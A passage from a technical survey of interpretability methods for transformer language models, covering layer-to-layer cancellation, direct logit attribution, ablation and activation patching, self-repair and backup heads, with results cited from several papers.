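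Janiak and colleagues replaced L0H2's input with unrelated text 300 times, and the head's score hardly changed. The same replacement strongly changed the scores of the other top-ranked heads on these prompts. L0H2 therefore favors "bottom" regardless of the prompt.

A constant push toward a token could still be a real contribution, since a bias also affects the prediction. The score misleads here because later heads remove most of the push. Janiak and colleagues chose the tokens to produce this failure, and they studied one head in one small model. Their results show that the failure can happen, but not how often it would occur in an ordinary analysis.

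### Opposition between adjacent layers

Later work looked for cancellation in larger models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) compares the outputs of whole layers, where a layer's output is the sum of its attention and feed-forward outputs at one token. Patrawala and colleagues computed the cosine between the outputs of every pair of layers and averaged it over about 100,000 tokens of WikiText.

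In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), the paper reports a negative cosine between adjacent layers, about −0.2 on average and as low as −0.4 for some pairs. The effect was strongest in the first two thirds of the network. Layers further apart were mostly at right angles or positively aligned. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show the pattern.

The average may be somewhat weaker than −0.2. Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *Closed Gates Leak*, reran the released procedure on Llama 3.1 8B and got −0.123 over the layers in question, with the strongest pairs at −0.212.

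Both figures correspond to much less cancellation than the near-total erasure of L0H2's output. If two layers write vectors of equal length with a cosine of −0.2, the second removes 20 percent of the first. Only 4 percent of the second vector's squared length lies along the first, so most of what the second layer writes is orthogonal to the first layer's output.

Even so, a cosine of −0.2 is large for vectors this wide. For random vectors with 4,096 entries, the cosine has a standard deviation of about 0.016, so −0.1 is more than six standard deviations below zero. Real layer outputs are not spread evenly over all directions, so Patrawala and colleagues also paired adjacent layers' outputs from different tokens. These cosines averaged −0.004 with a standard deviation of 0.033, which puts −0.1 about three standard deviations below the mean. The opposition therefore involves what the two layers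 write at the same token. These comparisons don't establish its cause, because the second layer's input includes the first layer's output.

**Growth during training.** In OLMo 7B, the pattern was absent 5 percent of the way through pretraining, began to appear at 21 percent, and then grew stronger. Two OLMo 2 models developed it in the same way. The models therefore learn it during pretraining.

**Differences between tokens.** Patrawala and colleagues counted a correction whenever an adjacent pair of sub-layers had a cosine below −0.1. In 79,000 tokens of text related to 100 writing requests, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 12.41 corrections at a newline and 7.63 at "sustainability". Counts tended to be high for numbers, dates and punctuation, and low for ordinary English words. They also rose by about one for every 1,000 tokens of preceding text. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that corrections are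 more common where a token's meaning depends on its context.

That explanation is plausible, but the token lists are weak evidence for it. "Jul" has one of the highest counts, and the count is the same in all 100 of its occurrences. The token probably comes from a fixed header in front of every request, so its count is for one position in one repeated text.

Feed-forward outputs opposed both earlier feed-forward outputs and earlier attention outputs. Attention outputs opposed earlier feed-forward outputs but aligned with other attention outputs. Feed-forward sub-layers therefore seem to do most of the correcting.

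To test for a causal link, Patrawala and colleagues scaled one layer's output up or down in the next layer's input. The next layer's opposition grew almost linearly with the size of that output, up to twice its normal size. When they removed the output entirely, the next layer sometimes wrote in the removed output's direction, though this may be a separate kind of compensation that appears only after ablation.

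### Does the next layer reject particular content?

These measurements establish that the next layer responds to the previous one by partly opposing it. Patrawala and colleagues offer an interpretation they call propose-and-reject, in which a layer writes several candidate features and the next layer removes those that don't fit the context. At "202" in "1,808,202", for example, one layer might write features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might remove the wrong ones. They say they did not test this hypothesis.

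Patrawala and colleagues' main evidence that the correction is selective comes from the layer's Jacobian, a matrix that describes how its output changes when its input changes slightly. Each of the matrix's main directions has a number that describes how the layer responds to a small addition to the stream in that direction. At −1, the layer fully cancels the addition, and at 0.5 it adds another half. They took the 50 directions in which the previous layer's output was strongest, which together accounted for at least 15 percent of its variance. The numbers for these directions formed two clusters, near −1 and near 0.5, whereas a layer that shrank everything equally would have produced only one.

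Dam and Gopalakrishnan ran the comparison that this argument needs, which is to see what the next layer does to vectors other than the previous layer's output. In Llama 3.1 8B, they applied the same analysis to three kinds of direction:

| Direction | Layer's response along it |
|---|---|
| Previous layer's output at this token | −0.339 |
| The same layer's output at another token | −0.350 |
| Random direction | −0.306 |

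The layer opposes an output from a different token just as strongly, even though that output was never a proposed update to this token. The two clusters also appeared for the other token's output. In all ten of the examined models that have gated feed-forward sub-layers, the feed-forward sub-layer opposed the token's own previous output slightly less than it opposed another token's.

The opposition arises because the gate value that multiplies a neuron's input usually falls below zero when the gate closes. With SiLU, a common gate function, it can go as low as −0.278. Suppose a neuron reads the direction (1, 0), writes in the same direction, and has a gate value of −0.2. If its input from the stream is 1, it writes (−0.2, 0), which removes a fifth of what it read. Between 62 and 83 percent of gates are closed at a typical token, and more than half of the neurons write roughly along the direction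 they read, so these small subtractions add up.

To measure the total, Dam and Gopalakrishnan removed the previous layer's output $v$ from the feed-forward sub-layer's input and recomputed the result. The next layer's output $c$ then splits along $v$ as

$$\frac{v \cdot c}{v \cdot v} = A + C - D$$

where $A$ is what attention writes along $v$, $C$ is what the feed-forward sub-layer would write along it even with $v$ missing from its input, and $D$ is how much less it writes because $v$ is there. The layers cancel when $D$ is larger than $A + C$. During the training of OLMo-1B, $D$ grew from 0.004 to 0.304, while $C$ stayed between 0.120 and 0.175 and $A$ stayed near zero.

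When Qwen2.5-0.5B was trained further while the negative side of its gate function was gradually removed, its average cosine between adjacent layers went from −0.184 to 0.021. With the same extra training but an unchanged gate function, the average cosine ended at −0.170. Llama-3.2-1B gave a similar result in a single run. Both modified models became worse at predicting text, but the comparison is good evidence that leaky gates cause the cancellation in these models.

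The propose-and-reject hypothesis is therefore much less convincing than it was in 2025. General shrinkage would also explain why opposition grows in proportion to the previous layer's output. The hypothesis could still hold for particular features, because Dam and Gopalakrishnan tested only directions. This kind of cancellation may not occur in every model, since two mixture-of-experts models, OLMoE-1B-7B and gpt-oss-20b, had positive cosines between adjacent layers (0.031 and 0.187).

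The main consequence for attribution is that negative feed-forward scores can be routine. In the ten gated models, the next feed-forward sub-layer shrank an average direction by 15 to 46 percent. Dot-product attribution credits the sub-layer that wrote a vector with all of it, and gives the next feed-forward sub-layer a negative score for shrinking it, whether or not the content was wrong. This shrinkage may also account for some of the erasure that Csordás and colleagues inferred from negative cosines in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B.

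### Reporting terms that cancel

One remedy is to score a term at several depths. In the invented example, with the (0, 2) written between the other two vectors, the writer's scores are

| Stream after | Vector | Writer's share | Writer's projection ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer | (10, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sub-layer in between | (10, 2) | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Eraser | (1, 2) | 2.00 | 0.10 |

The share doubles as the output disappears because the squared length of the whole vector, which is the share's denominator, falls from 104 to 5, while the dot product with the writer's output falls only from 100 to 10. The projection ratio is better for showing when the output disappears, but it doesn't show whether any sub-layer used the output first. It can also rise again if an unrelated sub-layer writes in the same direction.

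Janiak and colleagues recommend testing varied prompts with different correct next tokens. This takes little effort, and it would have shown that L0H2's score for "bottom" over "top" is about the same on any text. It works less well when a sub-layer's output varies with the prompt and a later sub-layer erases it. They also recommend activation patching to capture indirect effects.

Shares and frozen-scale logit scores are both additive, so an analyst can merge the writer and the eraser into one term with a share of 0.2. Deciding what to merge is difficult because the six heads that erase L0H2's output may also do other work, which merging their entire outputs would hide.

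A more careful version combines the writer with only the part of the eraser's output that responds to the writer. Janiak and colleagues isolated this response for attention heads, and Dam and Gopalakrishnan isolated it for feed-forward sub-layers. Suppose the eraser would have written (−2, 0) even without the writer's output in its input. Its response to the writer is then (−7, 0). The writer and this response together have a share of 0.6, and the eraser's remaining (−2, 0) has a share of −0.4.

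This remedy is the most informative, but it requires rerunning part of the model, and the group has no natural boundary. Dam and Gopalakrishnan found that a feed-forward sub-layer two layers later still opposes the same output at 90 to 95 percent of the next layer's rate. Including the responses of all later sub-layers gives the writer's total effect, which is no longer a score of the writer's own vector.

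It is easier to report the positive and negative totals separately. In the invented example, the totals along (1, 0) are +10 and −9, which can't be recovered from the net score of 1. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) measured these totals for individual neurons and attention channels, where a channel is one of the numbers a head computes. Across 18 models, the scores against the predicted token added up to a median of seven times the net score.

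With this much cancellation, the number of components behind a prediction depends heavily on the definition. Oskin ranked the 46,080 components of a 12-layer model by score and counted how many it took to reach 90 percent of the total:

| Total used | Components needed (median) |
|---|---|
| Net score | 53 |
| Positive scores only | 11,974 |
| Absolute values of all scores | 23,971 |

Oskin argues for using the net score because most of the opposing scores come from the model regulating its residual stream, not from a competing prediction. Fewer components are needed to reach the net score, which makes the result easier to interpret, but the arithmetic alone does not justify this choice. If three components score 3, 3 and −5, the net is 1, and either of the first two exceeds it alone. The scores do not show which of them the −5 cancelled, so Oskin also tested the ranking by removing components.

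The positive and negative totals also depend on how finely the analyst divides the vector. In the invented example, the totals are 10 and 9 when the writer and the eraser are separate terms, and 1 and 0 when the two are merged. Totals for neurons therefore can't be compared with totals for sub-layers, even for the same model and prompt.

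## Whether the scores predict the effect of removing a sub-layer

Removing a component and rerunning the model measures the component's total effect on the output. A direct logit score measures only its direct effect, and a share measures how much of the final vector it makes up. Researchers often use removal to check an attribution score, expecting the prediction to get worse if the score is high, but the three measures can differ widely even in a model with two sub-layers.

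Suppose the embedding at the last position is (0, −1) and attention adds (2, 0). The feed-forward sub-layer takes the first coordinate of its input, which is 2, and multiplies it by (−1, 2), so it adds (−2, 4). The final vector is (0, 3). Let the output direction for token A minus token B be (0, 1), and leave out the final normalization:

| Term | Vector | Share | Direct effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
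| Embedding | (0, −1) | −0.33 | −1 | −1 |
| Attention | (2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Feed-forward | (−2, 4) | 1.33 | 4 | 4 |
| Sum | (0, 3) | 1 | 3 | 7 |

The attention output is at right angles to both the final vector and the output direction, so its score is zero with either one. But without the attention output, the feed-forward sub-layer receives a 0 and adds nothing, so the final vector is (0, −1) and B gets the higher logit. The direct effects add up to the actual logit difference of 3. The total effects add up to 7 because the feed-forward output depends on both sub-layers and is counted once for each.

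For any term $t$ and output direction $d$, write $u$ for a later sub-layer's normal output and $u'$ for its output after the removal of $t$. With the normalization still left out, removing $t$ lowers the logit difference by

$$t \cdot d + \sum_{u} (u - u') \cdot d$$

Dot-product attribution gives only the first part, the direct effect. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) derived this correspondence in the language of causal inference. With a frozen scale, direct logit attribution equals the direct effect of setting a term to zero while every other output keeps its recorded value. The two differ when the scale is recomputed, by 49 percent for the heads of GPT-2 Small. The sum over $u$ is the indirect effect, which is the only effect that sub-layers at earlier positions have.

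### Low scores with large effects, and the reverse

Models do something close to the invented example when they list facts. Yan and Jia (2025), in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, asked Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B for three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. In the middle layers, the attention outputs at the last position raised the logit of the subject, such as the country's name, but hardly affected the answers' logits. Most of the increase in the answers' logits came from the feed-forward sub-layers.

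Direct scores for the answers would therefore make middle-layer attention look unimportant. To test this, Yan and Jia added noise to the subject's tokens and then restored individual activations to their original values. Restoring certain activations raised the answer's probability by about 0.55 or more, and for attention the effect was largest in the middle layers at the last position. Attention moves information about the subject to that position, and the feed-forward sub-layers use it to produce answers. On the city prompts, attention also promoted the answers somewhat, so the two roles are not fully separate.

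A sub-layer can also have a high score but little effect when removed. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) studied cases where models write the wrong sign in a mathematical result. In a Phi model, one head added 2.89 to the wrong sign's lead on one kind of problem, more than any feed-forward sub-layer did. Removing the head changed the lead by only −0.46, and that effect disappeared when the experiment was repeated. In a Gemma model, some late heads had direct scores of zero, but removing them still changed the lead through later feed-forward sub-layers.

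### Predicting words from single terms in BERT

Mickus and colleagues ran an earlier kind of test on BERT in 2022. They used the four terms of its final vector, separately and in combination, to recover masked words. In the first version of the test, they passed each sum to the output layer that BERT had learned in training. In the second, they trained a new linear read-out for each sum. The last column below is the drop in accuracy, with BERT's own output layer, when one term is missing from the full sum:

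| Term | Own output layer | New read-out | Drop when missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input, i | 3.08% | 15.06% | 0.16 points |
| Attention, h | 39.64% | 49.28% | 7.92 points |
| Feed-forward, f | 1.36% | 53.77% | 22.10 points |
| Biases and means, c | 4.44% | 9.72% | 24.88 points |
| Full vector | 57.33% | 55.69% | |

The feed-forward term $f$ has the largest share of BERT's output vector, but it gives the lowest accuracy when passed alone through BERT's own output layer. Its accuracy is 1.36 percent, while always guessing "the" would be right about 6 percent of the time. Adding the bias term $c$ to $f$ raises accuracy to 48.78 percent, although $c$ is nearly useless alone. Mickus and colleagues conclude that the output layer depends heavily on receiving the two together. One possible reason is that $f$ contains a large constant part that favors the same few words everywhere, and that $c$ normally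 cancels it.

The accuracy of a single term therefore shows whether BERT's output layer can use that term without the others. It is a poor predictor of the term's effect in the full sum, where removing $f$ reduces accuracy nearly three times as much as removing $h$.

The new read-out tests whether some linear map can extract the information from a term. It extracts more from the feed-forward term than from the attention term. This doesn't establish that BERT uses the information in the same way, since the new read-out can use patterns that BERT's own output layer doesn't.

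For word senses, the ranking was reversed. Mickus and colleagues trained small classifiers to decide which sense of a word a sentence uses. Always choosing the most frequent sense is right 57 percent of the time. Averaged over five runs, accuracy was 66.68 percent with the attention term, 64.62 percent with the feed-forward term and 65.95 percent with the full vector. Removing the feed-forward term $f$, BERT's largest, from the full vector raised accuracy to 66.69 percent. The differences are small but well above the variation between runs. A term's share of the vector is the same for every task, even though its usefulness varies.

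None of these tests measures a total effect. Mickus and colleagues removed terms from vectors the model had already computed, so the feed-forward term they scored by itself came from sub-layers that had received attention's output.

### Skipping whole layers

Csordás and colleagues did rerun the model. They skipped one layer of Llama 3.1 70B at a time by passing its input straight to the next layer, and let everything after it recompute. If $c_l$ is what a later layer normally adds to the stream and $\bar c_l$ is what it adds after the skip, the layer's response is

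$$\frac{\lVert c_l - \bar c_l \rVert}{\lVert c_l \rVert}$$

They took the largest response over all positions and prompts, so that even a rare dependence would count. They also measured how much the model's output probabilities changed.

Skipping a layer in the second half of the model only weakly affected what later layers added, but it changed the output probabilities about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. The short output vectors of these layers are therefore a poor guide to their total effect on the next token.

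In another version of the experiment, Csordás and colleagues picked a random position, skipped the layer only at positions up to that one, and measured the effect only at later positions. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model barely changed later layers' outputs there, except for a few layers at the very top. This is consistent with the small effect of second-half layers on later predictions. Late layers seem to refine the prediction at the current position, while early layers also prepare information that later positions use.

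If late layers respond little to one another, most of their total effect on the current token should be direct, which supports using direct logit attribution. But a small response can still matter if it lies along the output direction. Suppose a later layer's output changes from (10, 1) to (10, 2). The change is only about 10 percent of the output's length, but the layer's score along (0, 1) doubles. These experiments used only 10 prompts, so they are better evidence for the broad pattern than for any particular layer.

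### Comparing scores with ablation and patching

McGrath and colleagues compared the direct and total effects of every sub-layer in a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla. They measured both effects at the last position, on the logit of the model's top prediction. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as the start of a sentence about which sport Honus Wagner played. To remove a sub-layer's output, they replaced it with the same sub-layer's output on another prompt, and they averaged the results over 15 such replacements.

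McGrath and colleagues found that the total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most prompts and layers. This is unexpected, because removing a useful output should also harm any later sub-layers that rely on it. The two measures were also poorly correlated except in late layers. Early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect.

*reward-lens* found an even weaker relationship in reward models, which rate a response with one number instead of predicting the next token. The final step of a reward model is a dot product with a single vector, so that vector can serve as the output direction. The library's author scored the 64 sub-layers of two 8-billion-parameter models this way. The comparison was activation patching, which replaced a sub-layer's outputs on a preferred response with its outputs on a worse one. If the two methods had ranked the sub-layers alike, the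 rank correlation between the sizes of their scores would have been close to 1:

| Type of response pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | 0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | 0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

On the helpfulness pair, the last three feed-forward sub-layers in Skywork had the three highest direct scores, with the last scoring 5.60. However, the first feed-forward sub-layer had the largest patching effect, at 30.31.

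Each number in the table comes from one pair of responses. The comparison used only three pairs from the full dataset, which has about 695 per model. *reward-lens* acknowledges this limitation and treats the individual correlations as point estimates.

The comparison is also uneven because the direct score covers a sub-layer's output at the final token only, while the patch replaces its outputs at every token. Patching the first feed-forward sub-layer therefore changes the model's information about nearly every word in the response, so a large effect is expected. A fairer test would patch the final token alone. The results are still a good reason not to use direct scores to find important early sub-layers.

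A dot product can include indirect effects if the analyst first moves the output direction back through the later sub-layers. In the invented example, the feed-forward sub-layer outputs (−1, 2) for each unit in the first coordinate, which adds 2 along the output direction (0, 1). The effective output direction before that sub-layer is therefore (2, 1). Its dot product with the attention output is (2, 0) · (2, 1) = 4, and its dot product with the embedding is −1. Both equal the total effects.

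*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to whole models. The method records one run, then carries a token's unembedding vector backward through every sub-layer. Real sub-layers are not linear, so the method approximates them around the recorded values. It divides credit, equally by default, between the paths that carry content, such as value vectors, and the paths that control it, such as attention scores and gates.

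The method was compared with activation patching for all 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B on 200 "Mary and John" prompts. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.80, and their top 20 heads had 14 in common. Among heads with a real effect under patching, the rank correlation was 0.905 and the signs always agreed. Over all heads, the rank correlation was only 0.39, because about 900 of them have almost no effect and their order is mostly noise. Ranking components with almost no effect may also have lowered the correlations in *reward-lens*, which ranked every sub-layer.

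This agreement is much better, and the method needs only one forward and one backward pass, but the result comes from one task. Jantsch and colleagues note that the method misses heads that suppress competing answers, because it follows a single token's logit. When they removed and restored the top-ranked components on this task, ranking heads by how active they were gave a slightly better overall result than their method (92.9 against 86.9). On factual prompts, their method was clearly better (123.5 against 92.8).

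### Self-repair

Total effects can be smaller than direct effects because later sub-layers change their outputs in ways that partly make up for the loss. This is called self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit after a head is removed, and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's own direct effect. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

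McGrath and colleagues give two simple ways in which removing a component could have no effect. Suppose a component writes $x$ and a later one writes $f$, so that the output is $x + f$. If $f$ is always $-x$, the output is zero with or without $x$. This is erasure, which also happens in ordinary runs. Alternatively, $f$ could be zero normally and equal to the missing value when $x$ is removed, so that the output stays the same.

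When McGrath and colleagues replaced the output of Chinchilla's attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer's logit, while other attention layers hardly changed. Several feed-forward sub-layers that had been lowering the logit lowered it less. At middle layers, these responses restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. In layer 23 of 32, the size of the direct effect explained 92 percent of the variance in the compensation, and nearly all of that compensation came from feed-forward sub-layers.

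Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a model. McGrath and colleagues' Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

Rushing and Nanda tested single heads on ordinary text instead of whole attention layers on factual prompts. Self-repair was still common in the later layers of several model families, but it was incomplete and erratic. The model could fully compensate for a head's removal at one token and not at all at the next. Sometimes it overcompensated, so removing the head raised the correct token's logit. An analyst therefore cannot correct a direct score by a fixed percentage.

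**Repair by normalization.** Part of the repair requires no response from any sub-layer, because removing a head usually lowers the final scale and so enlarges what remains. If $S$ is the original scale and $S'$ the new one, the logit changes by

$$\left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

If a logit is 15, a head's direct effect on it is 0.5, and removing the head lowers the scale by about 2 percent, then $S/S'$ is 1.02 and the logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. This drop is less than half the head's direct effect because the small change in scale applies to the entire logit.

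Rushing and Nanda estimate that when a head is removed, normalization makes up for about 30 percent of its direct effect on average, although they warn against treating the figure as precise. Another part of the compensation comes from a small number of feed-forward neurons that normally counteract the head's effect and do so less once the head is removed. For one head in Llama 7B, the strongest such neuron restored at least 10 percent of the direct effect in over 40 percent of cases. The neurons involved vary from prompt to prompt.

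### Spare parts or counterweights

The Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 Small are the standard example of components with backups. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three, and the logit difference between the two names changed by only 0.28 from 2.57. Eight backup heads compensated for most of the loss. Removing these along with the three Name Movers did 1.9 times as much damage as expected from the heads' individual effects.

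Scores from a normal run may not reveal such backups. Two heads might both add nothing to the output, even though one would write "Mary" if the Name Movers were missing and the other would never do anything. Gong and colleagues prove that two components like these can be identical on any score based on the intact model, including the effect of removing each one alone.

Their solution is to measure each head's removal effect twice, with and without the Name Movers, and rank heads by the increase. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this identified the known backups with a score of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. Direct logit attribution scored 0.971 when they ranked heads by how much its scores changed after the Name Movers were removed. That comparison favors it somewhat, because Wang and colleagues had originally identified the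 backups in a similar way. Still, it suggests that the problem is not the dot product itself but taking it only in the normal run, which doesn't show what the backups would do in another.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most compensation happens without anything switching on. They gave four models true and false versions of the same statement and asked for a verdict. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half the total effect on the verdict. They changed the activation of these core neurons by a controlled amount, which they call a dose and write as $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$ the activation is normal, at 0 it is halfway between its values for the two versions, and at −1 it has the value from the opposite version.

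For each component after the core, they then measured how much it supported the correct verdict. Between −1 and 1, this support was close to a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \mathrm{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

A component with a negative $\gamma$, or counterweight, opposes the core in proportion to the core's signal. Removing that signal also removes the opposition, so the component appears to compensate for the loss. One neuron in Gemma 2 9B went from −2.1 in the normal model to 3.9 as the core's signal was weakened and then reversed.

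Of 81 components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. The lines also predicted the effects of intermediate doses not used to fit them. Ahmad and colleagues chose components that write words related to truth or falsehood, so the proportions may not hold for components in general. Normalization explained at most 4.5 percent of the compensation in the cases they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's 30 percent. Changing one or two neurons probably alters the final vector's length less than removing a whole head does.

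The two accounts can both fit the same component. A component with $\mathrm{own} = 2$ and $\gamma = -2$ contributes 0 in the normal model, 2 when the core's signal is removed and 4 when it is reversed. It would look like a dormant backup in Gong and colleagues' test and lie exactly on Ahmad and colleagues' line. In GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach on the "Mary and John" prompts followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

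*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) also found both kinds of response in Pythia-410M. As the first ten retrieval heads were removed one by one, backup heads contributed more, and heads that suppress the predicted token gradually stopped suppressing it. Removing the retrieval heads' output only from the backup heads' direct inputs did not produce the same backup response, so at least part of the signal seems to travel through other components.

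### Ablation as a standard

A sub-layer can have a high direct score and a total effect near zero without the score being wrong. In a normal run, the Name Movers write the answer, and the backups do so only after the Name Movers are removed. Rushing and Nanda point out that when the model fully compensates for removing a component, it is unclear what that component's "true effect" is. McGrath and colleagues suggest that more important components are more likely to be robust to ablation, in which case a small total effect would be weak evidence that a component is unimportant.

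Ablation can also put the model in a state that no text would produce. Setting a head's output to zero is the most drastic of the common choices because it can considerably change the length of the stream. For one head in Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda compared three replacements on the tokens where the head had its largest direct effect. The final normalization scale shrank on every token with zeros, on 98.75 percent with the head's average output, and on 90.66 percent with its output on unrelated text. For another head in the same model's last attention sub-layer, zeros sometimes raised the correct logit even though the head had been contributing positively to it. Normalization alone caused this, since no later sub-layer could have.

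Even for a single neuron, the same replacement can have different effects on different prompts. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false version. On Ahmad and colleagues' scale, setting the activation to zero is a dose of −2 for the true statement, which reverses the neuron's signal and moves it past the false version's value. For the false statement, it is a dose of +2, which makes the signal stronger than normal. An average over both statements would combine these opposite effects.

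Zeroing a head at the wrong point in the computation can greatly change its measured effect. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compared two ways of zeroing heads in GPT-2 Small. The naive version zeroed values after the matrix that combines the heads' results, where they no longer belong to a single head. The corrected version zeroed values before that matrix. The two sets of effects had a correlation of 0.057 and shared none of their top five heads. The corrected effects were stable, with a rank correlation of 0.974 between two sets of prompts, but the top heads did not clearly matter more for the task being studied than for other text.

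These problems are less serious when the goal is to separate important heads from unimportant ones. A few heads usually matter far more than the rest, so they often still rank near the top despite partial repair. For example, Gema and colleagues used ablation to distinguish the heads that find a fact hidden in a long text from other heads that contribute just as much to the answer's logit.

Rushing and Nanda recommend freezing the final normalization, replacing a component's output only along chosen paths, or using replacement values other than zero. But if an analyst freezes the normalization scale and every later sub-layer, setting a term to zero lowers the logit by exactly its dot-product score, so the agreement is guaranteed and is not evidence that the scores predict the effect of an ordinary removal. Freezing only the suspected backup heads is more informative. When Gong and colleagues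 removed the Name Movers and held the heads found by their method at their normal outputs, the logit difference fell sharply, which confirmed that those heads had been compensating for the removal.
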